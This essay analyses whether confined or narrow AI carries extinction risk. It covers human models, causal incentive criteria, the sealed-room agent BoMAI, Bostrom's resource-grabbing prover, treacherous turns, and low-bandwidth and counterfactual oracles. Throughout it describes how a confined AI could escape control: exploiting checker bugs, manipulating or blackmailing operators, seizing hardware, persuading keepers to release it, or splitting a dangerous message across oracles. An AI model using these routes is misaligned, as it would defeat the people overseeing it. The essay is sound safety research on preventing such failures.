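# Narrow AI kept out of the real world: how much extinction risk it carries, and whether it can secure a good future

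## The argument and the terms it uses

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent in one or a few domains, such as chess, protein structure or theorem proving. People usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work humans do. AI safety researchers worry mainly about AGI, because a system that understands the world well enough to pursue aims in it might pursue the wrong ones, and people might be unable to stop it. One response is to limit AI, either by restricting it to a single subject or by sealing it in an environment where nothing it does affects the outside world. This raises the questions of whether the limits would keep people safe and whether a system within them could do anything important.

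In early 2019 Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published a related proposal, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind and an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, where Garrabrant was a research fellow. Human values are hard to write down, so most plans for safe AGI have the machine learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons to be wary of this, chiefly that a system which knows what people approve of can pass their checks without doing the job well. They asked researchers to put more effort into building safe AGI that does not model people at all. They wanted concrete approaches that someone could try, since the little work of this kind they found was mostly theory. They did not consider their arguments decisive or ask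 anyone to abandon the other plans, but they thought designers should choose early whether to model people, since it should be done either very well or not at all.

Here, a human model is any representation inside a system that predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a program that takes a description of an outcome and predicts whether a person would approve of it. Their definition also covers systems that imitate human thinking without aiming to find out what people want. A system can develop a human model without anyone intending it. For example, a program that learns to predict the next word of human writing will also learn to predict a good deal about the writers.

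Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between two things a human model might capture. Preferences are what people would want on reflection, while approval is what they say yes to when asked, with the time and information they have. A city council might approve a transit plan because the presentation was good, then find that the buses do not connect with the trains. They argue that human models learn approval and similar proxies, and capture preferences only as far as those proxies track them. A reader of the post objected that "real" preferences are themselves an abstraction that somebody has to model, so there is no clear line between the two. The objection has some force for human values as a whole but much less for transit, as the same reader granted, because travel time and reliability can be measured without asking anyone's opinion of the plan.

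### A comment and its dilemma

Another reader's comment on the post shifted the argument from what a system knows about people to where it operates. Kumar and Garrabrant had listed some lines of safety research that do not depend on human models. One was the impact measure, a rule that penalises an AI for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. They conceded that such measures make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, and that agents of that sort probably need to model people anyway. The commenter picked up this concession and generalised it, dividing all AI systems into those that operate in the real world and those that do not. The result is three claims, which are easier to test one at a time:

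1. The confinement claim: AI systems that do not operate in the real world carry little existential risk.
2. The preferences claim: AI systems that do operate in the real world will probably learn about people and their preferences, and their builders must then solve the problems that this brings.
3. The trajectory proposal: the best version of what Kumar and Garrabrant ask for is a search for "a narrow AI that puts the world on a good trajectory".

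The commenter offered no argument for any of these claims and hedged two of them. In the confinement claim, the commenter wrote that the odds of catastrophe "seem low", and in the preferences claim, that learning about people is only probable. The commenter concluded from the confinement claim that if a system stays out of the world, it is hard to see what safety work on it would be for, beyond keeping it out. This is awkward for Kumar and Garrabrant, because safety research that avoids human models would be mostly unnecessary for confined systems and would leave the main difficulty unsolved for all the others.

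The trajectory proposal differs in kind from the other two. The commenter called it a steelman, meaning the strongest version of a position, which the person presenting it need not hold. The proposal describes something worth looking for but makes no prediction, so a person could accept the description while doubting that the thing exists.

The confinement claim and the preferences claim together form a dilemma for anyone who hopes to secure the future with AI that does not model people. A confined system is probably safe, but it seems to have no way of affecting the future. A system that operates in the world can affect the future, but it will probably learn about human preferences, which brings back the problem the designers hoped to avoid.

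The argument also depends on a premise the commenter left unstated, that a confined system cannot do much good. Without this premise, a confined system could be both safe and useful, and the dilemma would not hold. Kumar and Garrabrant had already raised the worry that such a system might do little good when they asked how one would get from a solved technical task to a better future.

There are three ways to respond to this dilemma. The first is to deny the unstated premise and argue that people can do a great deal with the answers of a system that never leaves its formal domain. The second is to deny that the preferences claim holds for every system that matters, since a program can take in data about the world without taking in much about people. The third is to accept the dilemma, let the system learn about preferences, and try to solve the resulting problems. Most of the research that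 Kumar and Garrabrant surveyed takes the third approach, while the steelman depends on one of the first two. Logically, the steelman has an advantage because it needs only one exception to a dilemma that has to hold for every candidate system. The practical difficulty is that this exception must be powerful enough to change the course of the world.

### Existential risk and a good trajectory

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could rebuild, so it would not qualify. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still qualify, because the loss would be permanent. The confinement claim is weaker than it may sound, because a program could carry little existential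 risk and still ruin many lives.

A good trajectory is a course of events on which humanity survives, stays in charge and can still correct its mistakes, even if the future is far from perfect. In the discussion under Kumar and Garrabrant's post, a commenter recommended that the first powerful AI aim for an acceptable trajectory and leave the best one for later. People on an acceptable trajectory can keep improving things, but an unacceptable one may take away that chance. A quarrelsome world with bad policies and working elections is on a good trajectory. A permanent tyranny is not, even if its rulers are human and its subjects are well fed, because nobody can correct its mistakes.

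The confinement claim concerns the risk that a system adds, while the trajectory proposal concerns the risk that it removes, including risk from AI systems that other people build. A chess program adds practically no risk but also removes none, so a laboratory that built only chess programs would leave the world as exposed as before to whatever its competitors were building. Evidence for the confinement claim, however good, therefore cannot by itself support the trajectory proposal. An AI that puts the world on a good trajectory has to change something outside itself, or give people the means to change it.

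### Narrow is not the same as confined

The commenter divided systems by whether they operate in the real world and then, in the steelman, asked for a narrow one, which is a separate property. The fewer things a system can do, the narrower it is. A system is confined if its training, inputs and actions all lie inside a formal or simulated domain, though people may still read its outputs. A system operates in the real world if it takes in data about the world, acts on it, or is rewarded for what happens in it, and each of these is a matter of degree.

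A trading program is narrow but not confined. It may only be able to buy and sell shares, but it reads live prices, sends orders that move those prices and is scored on its profit. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an even simpler hypothetical case, a parole algorithm that turns out to be a short formula combining the seriousness of the crime, the offender's age and the offender's race, with an enormous weight on race. The formula could not do an unrelated task such as playing chess, but it could keep people in prison.

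The opposite combination is a broad system that is cut off from the world. A general-purpose model is a system trained on broad data, mostly human text, that people can use for many tasks. An operator can run one on a computer with no network connection, give it only equations and let it return only proofs. Its inputs and actions then lie inside a formal domain, but its training data does not. On the strict definition, the model is therefore cut off without being confined, and it keeps whatever it learned about people from the text. A system that is both broad and fully confined would have to be something like an agent that learned many different skills inside a computer-generated world. Kumar and Garrabrant mention training in such worlds as a way to make human models less likely to arise.

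The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* also shows that a finished program may be narrow although the method that produced it is not. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned Go by playing against itself. DeepMind then applied the same learning procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and according to the post it reached world-champion level at chess within a day. The version that plays Go cannot play chess, but the same procedure can produce a champion at either game. Someone who promises to build only narrow AI may therefore have a method that works on many other tasks, and a rule that limited finished systems would not restrict that method.

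### Four questions about contact with the world

AI systems vary in how much contact they have with the world, so the commenter's two categories are too coarse for most real systems. Four questions help describe a system more precisely.

A system is trained on data and feedback, the signal that indicates which of its outputs were better. A program can learn from moves in a game, measurements of physical things, or people's words and judgements. Its feedback can come from a fixed rule, such as the rules of Go, or from events in the world, such as the trading program's profits.

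Systems differ in what they observe in use. Some receive one self-contained problem at a time, while others read live measurements, private messages or the open internet. A system can have broad access in use even if its training was closed off from the real world. The reverse is also possible, as the offline general-purpose model shows.

Whether a system is confined depends partly on what it can act on. A move in a simulated game changes only the game, while a command to a computer, an order to a stock exchange or the swing of a robot's arm affects the real world. People can also limit a system's contact with the world by redesigning the small part of it where the system works. In *What is AI Part 2 with Lucy Suchman*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Suchman remarks that robots have succeeded to the extent that people have closed off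 the worlds they work in. Her example is the automated assembly line, where engineers arrange everything to suit the machine. A welding robot acts on real steel, so it is not strictly confined, but it meets almost nothing that its designers did not put there.

Another question is who uses the outputs, though strictly speaking this concerns people rather than the system. The definition of confinement allows people to read what a confined system produces and doesn't restrict what they do with it. A mathematician locked in a cellar who pushed proofs under the door would have little contact with events outside, but if one of the proofs showed how to break a common cipher, whoever received it could use it to read many people's encrypted messages.

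The table applies the questions to six kinds of system. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, learned Go without records of human games. A theorem prover searches for proofs that a separate program, a proof checker, can verify step by step. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The weather model is a recent type that learns from past weather. A coding agent is a language model with permission to write and run software. The entries describe typical versions, and particular products differ.

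| System | What goes into the training | What it observes in use | What it can act on | Who uses the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games against itself, scored by the rules of Go | Positions on a board | Moves in the game | Go players and AI researchers |
| Theorem prover | Formal statements and proofs, many of them by people; verdicts of a proof checker | A statement to prove and a library of earlier results | Steps in a formal proof | Mathematicians; engineers who verify software and chips |
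| AlphaFold | Protein structures from laboratory measurements; protein sequences | The sequence of a protein | Nothing; it returns a predicted shape | Biologists and drug developers |
| Weather model | Decades of atmospheric records | Recent measurements of the atmosphere | Nothing; it returns a forecast | Forecasters, airlines, farmers, grid operators |
| Chatbot | Human writing; people's ratings of its answers | Users' messages, often files and web pages | Its readers, through text; more if it has tools | The general public |
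| Coding agent | Human writing and code; results of software tests | Files, error messages, often the internet | Files, programs, and the networks and accounts within its reach | Programmers and everyone who runs their software |

AlphaGo Zero is the only clear case of confinement. People invented Go, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles carry some trace of whoever set them, but the trace is faint. The theorem prover's place depends on how its builders trained it. If it learned only from machine-generated statements, it would belong with AlphaGo Zero. A prover that began as a language model has a chatbot's training but a Go program's range of action, and it is unclear where it belongs in the commenter's division.

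AlphaFold and the weather model fit the division worst. They take in data about the real world, so by the definition above they operate in it to some degree. But the data are about molecules and air, and neither system acts on anything directly. The preferences claim looks doubtful if it covers these systems. If it does not, "operating in the real world" has to mean something narrower than taking in facts about it, which the commenter did not specify.

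The chatbot and the coding agent may be the same model. The two rows differ largely in the permissions that people granted after most of the training was over and could later withdraw. A system's contact with the world therefore depends partly on how people deploy it. This makes contact easier to restrict than the system's knowledge, but also easier to expand by accident or under commercial pressure.

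The confinement claim is most plausible for systems that are closed in training, observation and action. The preferences claim depends on what enters through training and observation, and above all on how much of it is about people. The dilemma's unstated premise, that a confined system cannot do much good, concerns the table's last column, where even AlphaGo Zero has an entry. The steelman's system would have to be as closed as AlphaGo Zero, or at least involve people as little as AlphaFold does, and its users would have to be able to do something about humanity's survival.

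## Why a confined system would have little reason or means to cause extinction

The confinement claim rests on the argument that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction by its own choice. Its objective would have to depend on events in the world, so that changing those events could improve its score. It would also need a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of its actions, a channel through which those actions could reach the world, and enough ability to carry out a plan while people tried to stop it. The objective and the model would give it a reason to act on the world, and the channel and the ability would give it the means. A system that lacks any one of the four cannot cause extinction in this way, and a confined system seems to lack several.

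This argument covers only extinction that a system causes by its own choice. A program could do damage by accident, just as a virus kills people without having an objective or a model of anything. People could also use a confined system's outputs to do harm, which is a separate problem.

AlphaZero lacks everything on the list. Its objective is to win a game under fixed rules, and nothing that happens away from the board can turn a loss into a win. It predicts which moves are promising and who is likely to win, but it has no representation of the computer it runs on, the electricity it uses or the person it is playing. It can act only by making legal moves. Its ability is enormous but limited to board games. Almost nobody worries about a superhuman Go program, because more computing power and more practice games would make it better at Go without giving it an objective, a model or a means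 of acting that reached beyond Go.

Other systems are less clearly safe than AlphaZero. An offline general-purpose model that works only on equations, for example, may still have the knowledge and ability to cause extinction. Its safety then depends on lacking the other two conditions, an objective that depends on the world and a channel for affecting it, whereas AlphaZero lacks all four. This raises the question of what makes an objective independent of the world.

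### How to tell whether a system has an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for answering this question with causal influence diagrams. These consist of points, called nodes, and arrows that show what directly affects what, with no loops. One node is the decision, which is whatever the system outputs. Another is the utility, the score the system should maximise, and no arrows leave it. (If there are several utility nodes, the system maximises their sum.) The remaining nodes are facts about the setting. An arrow into the decision comes from something the system can observe before it decides.

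One of their examples is a program that recommends posts to a user and earns its score from clicks. Arrows run from the choice of posts to the clicks and from the clicks to the score. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. The program can therefore raise its score either by showing the user what they already like or by changing what they like. Everitt and colleagues suggest that posts which stir up strong emotions might make a user's clicks easier to predict and so raise the click rate.

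They call the second possibility an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. To define it for any variable X, imagine a system that follows the best possible policy for its score. Now let X take the value that some other decision, d, would have given it, and leave everything else about the system's behaviour as it was. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes the expected score, and if the same holds for every optimal policy:

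E[score when X is as d would make it] ≠ E[score]

Both expectations take into account what the system has observed. The definition leaves out side effects. A system might change X every time it acts, but if X makes no difference to the score, the system has no incentive to control X. This limits the definition's use for safety, since side effects can also hurt people.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility, so an incentive can be ruled out without calculating these expectations. The "only if" half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change the score. In either case, the system cannot affect its score through X.

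Without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce an incentive, which in the actual system might be tiny or absent. The criterion is therefore better for ruling out incentives than for establishing them, which suits the confinement claim. It cannot compare the strength of incentives, and it depends on whoever draws the diagram knowing all the causal connections, since a missing arrow could make a dangerous system look safe. The theorem also covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for acting over time.

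### Three theorem provers

Under this criterion, a theorem prover's incentives depend heavily on how its builders score it. Suppose a prover receives one formal statement at a time and returns a proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. The path runs from the proof to the checker's verdict and then to the score. A mathematician may later read the proof and publish it, but the score is already fixed by then, so no path leads from the mathematician to the score. This prover therefore has no incentive to influence the mathematician or anything the mathematician could change.

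The system does have an incentive to influence the checker's verdict, and the checker is a program that may have bugs. A string of symbols that exploited a bug would earn the same score as a real proof. The resulting false theorem could cause trouble for anyone who relied on it, but the system has no incentive to influence anything beyond the checker.

Now suppose that a reader's approval sets the score for the same statements and proofs. A clear and correct proof would win approval, but so might a long one with a well-hidden gap, or one that came with flattering remarks about the reader's taste. How much of the world lies between a proof and its score depends on how the reader decides. A verdict on the spot involves only the reader's mind, while one reached after a month of asking colleagues also involves the colleagues, their correspondence and whatever else might sway them.

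Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the post recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with the opinions they held before the program influenced them. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user. The builders of a prover can remove the same incentive more easily by letting a proof checker set the score, and people can still read the results. No such program exists for judging whether an argument is persuasive or a research plan is promising.

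In the last case, the checker again judges the proofs, but the score is the number of theorems the prover proves over several months. The prover can also influence the hardware it runs on, perhaps by submitting jobs to a shared computing cluster. If its behaviour gets it more machines, it can prove more theorems later and score higher. The path from the prover's behaviour to its score now includes the hardware and anything the prover could influence that affects the hardware, such as the cluster's schedule, the electricity budget and the staff who could switch the prover off.

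Whether the prover would benefit from getting more machines depends on the time period. Suppose it proves ten theorems a day and could double that rate by first spending thirty days only on getting more machines. Over 180 days, it would prove 3,000 theorems if it got the machines first and 1,800 if it didn't. Over a period of less than sixty days, it would prove fewer theorems if it got the machines first.

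The first prover is safe because of how its builders score it and what its outputs can affect before the score is final. Its subject can't be the reason, since all three provers do only mathematics.

### A general agent in a sealed room

Many useful tasks have no proof checker, so a person has to judge the results. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, studied whether a very capable system could still be safe in that situation. Their design is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose actions that bring it reward. People usually fear that an extremely capable system of this kind would get more reward by seizing control of it than by doing its task. It might then take over the world so that nobody could ever take the reward away. Cohen and colleagues think this would happen with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter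 had proposed earlier.

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is an agent designed to run on a computer with no outside connection, in a sealed room with one door. A human operator sits in the room with it. At each step, the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a short text back and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent is "myopic" because it chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode and ignores later ones.

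In this set-up, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the operator has given all the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. The agent therefore cannot increase its reward by changing the outside world, even by taking it over. It could still increase its reward by influencing the operator, just as the prover could influence the reader whose approval it needs, but the room prevents it from using anyone or anything else.

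Cohen and colleagues then explain why a reassuring diagram does not by itself prove that the agent will behave well. The agent has to learn how the world works, and it might learn something false. After the operator gives a reward, it is stored in the computer's memory, which can change. A clever agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would change the stored reward. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits two theories equally well, one in which its reward is whatever the operator gives and another in which it is whatever the memory ends up containing. An agent that believed the second theory would have a reason to influence the outside world.

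Their solution is to bias the agent against the second kind of theory. BoMAI treats each of a vast number of simple computing machines as a possible model of the world. It gives each model a starting weight, updates the weights with evidence and plans with the most probable model. Each machine has unlimited memory for calculations between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode. In the 2019 version, the starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which the outside world affects the current reward has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, which takes memory. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens can do that work after the episode, when memory is unlimited.

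From this, Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, a second person who sometimes chooses the agent's actions for it. The agent calls on the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so, and the probability of this falls towards zero. The second result, on safety, concerns what they call benign models, in which the reward does not depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have affected. As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no advantage in influencing the outside world.

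The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the world must be among the models that the agent considers, and the mentor's true way of acting must be among the policies it considers. This requires so many models that BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, and no real computer could run it.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign must use more memory during an episode than the true description does.
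- The room must let no information out while the door is closed, and nobody must have tampered with the computer.

The memory assumption is the most doubtful of these. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in a public leaderboard for simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median. Tasks described by two or three variables needed networks whose widest layer had 20 units or fewer, while two walking tasks with 24 variables each needed 400 and 1,600. Larger environments tended to need more memory, but the trend was loose, since the two walking tasks differed by a factor of four despite having the same number of variables. A loose trend across ten unrelated tasks is weak evidence for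 an assumption about every accurate model that is not benign. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that fully contains it.

The safety result also doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible, but a single failure during that period could be disastrous.

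Inside the room, the agent has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as an existential danger, because people who discover a bad answer can try again with better questions. The agent might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside. They reply that it could carry out such a threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by going home and doing nothing. This seems right for an operator who recognises the threat, but one who unknowingly carried out the agent's plan would be harder to protect.

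BoMAI is not strictly a confined system, since it learns from whatever the operator types and a person supplies its reward. It could learn a great deal about people. Of the four conditions, it could have the model, the ability and, through the operator, a weak channel. The proof concerns the fourth, an objective that the outside world can affect. Encouragingly, lacking such an objective might be enough on its own to make a system safe, but the proof relies on many assumptions and covers an agent that nobody can build. The case for AlphaZero's safety doesn't depend on those assumptions, because AlphaZero lacks much more than such an objective.

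### What could go wrong with the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine turns the matter around it into computers to help with the calculation, and people do not survive. If a goal in pure mathematics can lead to extinction, restricting AI to mathematics seems to offer little protection.

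Bostrom's machine resembles a prover that gains from extra hardware and has no deadline, rather than one that a checker scores on one problem at a time. It also has a model of the physical world and can rearrange that world. If it lacked an objective that more hardware would help it achieve, a model of the world, or a way to act on it, the machine would just work on the problem with the computer it had.

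The example still shows the risk of relying on deadlines alone. A prover with one hour per problem on a networked computer would have a much better chance of finding the proof in time if it could take over a hundred other machines in the first five minutes. A short deadline rules out only slow plans. To remove the incentive altogether, the builders must ensure that nothing the prover does can affect how much hardware it gets.

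A harder problem is that a trained system may not pursue the objective its builders trained it on. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, and many different goals could produce high scores during training. A prover scored on one problem at a time might end up with the goal of getting as many proofs accepted as possible, over any length of time. More hardware would serve that goal, even though hardware never affected the training score. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about policies that are optimal for the score in the diagram. The proof about BoMAI doesn't rule it out either, because BoMAI calculates which actions maximise its reward and does not pick up a goal through training. Most modern AI systems are neural networks that get their behaviour from training.

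Keeping people out of the training may make this worse. In a public conversation two years after the post, Garrabrant granted that a system that has to discover how to reason without learning it from people might reason in an alien way that is hard to understand. That would make it harder to notice that the system had acquired the wrong goal.

The best argument that a confined system would have little reason to cause extinction is that it can only have goals about things it can represent. A Go program might come to value capturing stones more than winning, which would make it a worse player, but its goal would still be about stones. A system must be able to represent hardware to want more of it, and it needs a channel to the outside world to get it. This argument is strong for AlphaZero but much weaker for a general-purpose model that proves theorems offline, because that model has read about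 computers, money and people and could have goals involving any of them. The safety of such a model may depend entirely on its having no channel to the outside world.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a further objection in the same conversation, when he and Garrabrant were discussing AI that does science and engineering without learning much about people. Shah mostly accepted that such a system would be fairly safe if it were only somewhat smarter than humans, since it would need to understand people to deceive them. He was much more worried about systems far beyond that level. If a system has goals, more resources will probably help it achieve them, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. A sufficiently capable system could learn about people quickly. It could then carry out what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, cooperating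 while it is weak and acting against people once it is strong enough to win.

Garrabrant answered that nobody should rely on such systems forever. They would have to be good enough for some important task, and people would then have to find another way to get human values into the future. Shah had no objection to postponing the problem. Garrabrant was conceding, though, that there is a limit to the safety of these systems, and neither claimed to know where it is.

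Shah's objection applies most directly to systems with goals that extra resources would help them achieve. If a prover's score depends on one problem at a time and on hardware it cannot affect, making the prover smarter does not let the outside world influence its score. But more ability can weaken the other protections. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent in their sealed room would infer that an outside world existed without ever observing it. A prover might guess something about mathematicians from the problems they choose and the way they write their proofs. It would also be better at finding flaws in the software that confines it. The confinement claim is therefore strong for a Go program, which would learn nothing about the world even with extreme ability, weaker for a system that does science in general, and weakest if that system has also picked up a goal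 its builders did not intend.

### Confinement as one safeguard among several

Since none of these protections is certain, it is natural to use several at once. A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post gave a calculation to show when this helps. Suppose an accident is under way and there are three safeguards, each of which works 60% of the time and would be enough on its own to prevent disaster. If they succeed or fail independently, all three fail 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so people are safe about 94% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, they all work or all fail together, so people are safe only 60% of the time, the same as with one safeguard.

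The commenter thought this was a good reason to work on confinement, impact measures and systems that people can safely interrupt. Much other safety research tries to make AI learn what people value, and the commenter considered the chance that confinement fails fairly independent of the chance that this learning fails. This view has some merit, because the two can fail for unrelated reasons. Misleading examples might keep a system from learning human values, but they wouldn't make someone more likely to break confinement by leaving a network cable plugged into a sealed computer.

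The failures can also share a cause, and even a fairly unlikely shared cause can greatly limit the protection that more safeguards provide. Suppose that something defeats all the safeguards together in one case out of ten, and that they work independently as before in the other nine. Three safeguards then keep people safe about 84% of the time. Adding seven more would raise this to just under 90%, and no number of safeguards could raise it above 90%.

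Several safeguards could fail from the same cause. A very capable system strains every safeguard at once, as it might both find a hole in its confinement and understand the people who check its work. The same people may also be responsible for more than one safeguard. In BoMAI's room, the operator judges the answers and decides when to open the door, so an operator whom the agent had thoroughly misled could fail at both. A company in a hurry to release a product may cut back on testing, monitoring and isolation at the same time.

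The four conditions have a similar weakness. A system can lack several of them for the same reason, so one decision can remove several protections at once. AlphaZero, for example, lacks all four because DeepMind trained and used it inside a game. If the owners of a theorem prover connect it to the internet to look up earlier results, they give it both a channel and a source of information about the world. If they also score it on how much money its theorems earn, they give it an objective that depends on what people do. The only protection left would then be any limits on its ability.

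## How the outputs of a confined system reach the world and can do harm

A confined system is useful only if people act on its answers, so any confined system worth building can affect the outside world at least through those people's actions. People can do harm by trusting a wrong or manipulative answer, or by misusing a correct one. Protection against wrong or manipulative answers depends mostly on whether people can check them before using them.

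### Checking an output before anyone uses it

A machine-checked proof is the easiest output to verify, since nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. But the proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people needed. Suppose engineers ask for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The engineers should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to spot in a sorting program but could be much harder in the requirements for a power station's software.

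Chemists can often measure fairly quickly whether a new molecule binds to its target protein, but finding out whether it is a safe medicine takes years of trials. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* summarises the argument of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that much of the most valuable human knowledge comes from experiments on people, such as drug tests. Even a careful trial will miss a side effect that appears only after the trial ends.

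People can simulate an engineering design, such as a bridge or an engine, build a prototype and load it until it breaks. They understand the physics well enough to find many faults before anyone depends on the design. But they test for the conditions they think of, and a design might fail only in one they missed, such as a rare combination of wind and cold. A test is also more informative if the system that produced the design did not learn to pass it.

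Nobody can check a forecast before the event, so people have to rely on the forecaster's record. A weather model makes a forecast every day, so it soon has a long record. A system that predicts wars ten years ahead would need decades to build one, and by then the world might have changed too much for the record to show whether its new forecasts can be trusted.

Advice can be hard to judge even after people follow it, because they don't see what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a funder who asks an AI which research project to support. Even if that project goes well, another might have gone better. They suggest also funding a project picked at random and scoring the AI on how much better its choice did than the random one. This costs more, and a single comparison is weak evidence, but it gives the funder something to measure.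 A government that asks whether to sign a treaty can't make this comparison, because it can't both sign and refuse.

### How much a short answer can do

If people cannot check an answer thoroughly, they can limit how much information it contains. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and k bits can distinguish at most 2^k answers, so three bits allow eight. If people have settled in advance how they would respond to each answer, the system can choose among at most eight courses of events, however intelligent it is. Its users can go through the possible answers beforehand and ask what would happen if they received each one.

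Nobody could search through every possible page of text for the one that would persuade a reader to do something disastrous. A page holds roughly 2,000 characters. Even at one bit per character, a low figure that allows for how predictable English is, there are 2^2000 possible pages, a number with 603 digits.

The same reasoning limits how much a hostile system could raise the probability of disaster. Suppose that picking an answer at random from the list would lead to disaster with probability q. For the worst answer on the list, the probability of disaster is then at most:

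2^k × q

If a k-bit answer chosen at random would cause a disaster with probability q, the worst answer would cause one with probability at most 2^k times q, because a random choice lands on that answer once in 2^k times. With three bits and a q of one in a million, a system trying to cause a disaster could raise the probability to at most eight in a million. For a page of text, 2^k is so large that this limit gives no protection.

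A system that can give only a few possible answers can still have very large effects. If generals have agreed to launch their missiles whenever a computer answers yes, one bit is enough to start a war. The users also have to count everything they can observe about the system as part of its output. If they can distinguish sixty different delays before an answer, the delay alone can carry almost six bits, about twice as much as a three-bit answer. Information also accumulates over repeated questions, so a hundred three-bit answers can carry 300 bits in total.

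### The low-bandwidth oracle

AI safety researchers call a system that can only answer questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracle designs that they argue would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent and wanted to escape. They assume that at least one possible message would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that could say anything would then send that message. Nobody knows whether such a message exists, but people have acted out the situation in an informal role-playing game where one player is the AI and tries to talk the other into letting it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the AI player won surprisingly often.

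A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. To allow more open-ended questions, the users might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. The estimate would be a guess, and testing it could be dangerous.

The oracle's score can still depend on what happens in the world. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list contains companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are n companies and the one that the oracle names comes in at rank r, the oracle scores:

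(n − r) / (n − 1)

Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

The oracle must maximize only its score for the current answer. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that look harmless separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that using several oracles can recreate this problem. Suppose the users trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which take ten bits to distinguish. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if the users can check and score the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets them both released.

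### Forecasts that change what they predict

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not stop it from making its own predictions come true. If it names a company, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the classic example of a bank run. Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. A one-bit answer from an oracle is enough to cause this. Since "it will fail" and "it will survive" could each turn out to be accurate, an oracle scored on accuracy would do equally well with either answer, and its score gives it no reason to avoid causing the failure.

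*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prove false, because they hope to prevent the harm. An oracle scored on accuracy would lose points if people acted on its warning and prevented the harm it predicted.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids both problems. In most cases, the oracle gives its answer and shuts down with a score of zero before anyone reads it. Occasionally, a random event erases the answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic system later scores the answer against what actually happened. The oracle's answer affects its score only when the answer is erased, so it should always give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

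Suppose the question is about some quantity F, such as a company's profit in three months, and the oracle answers with a number o. A suitable score is minus the squared error in the erased cases and zero in the others, which gives:

expected score = −P(erased) × E[(F − o)² | erased]

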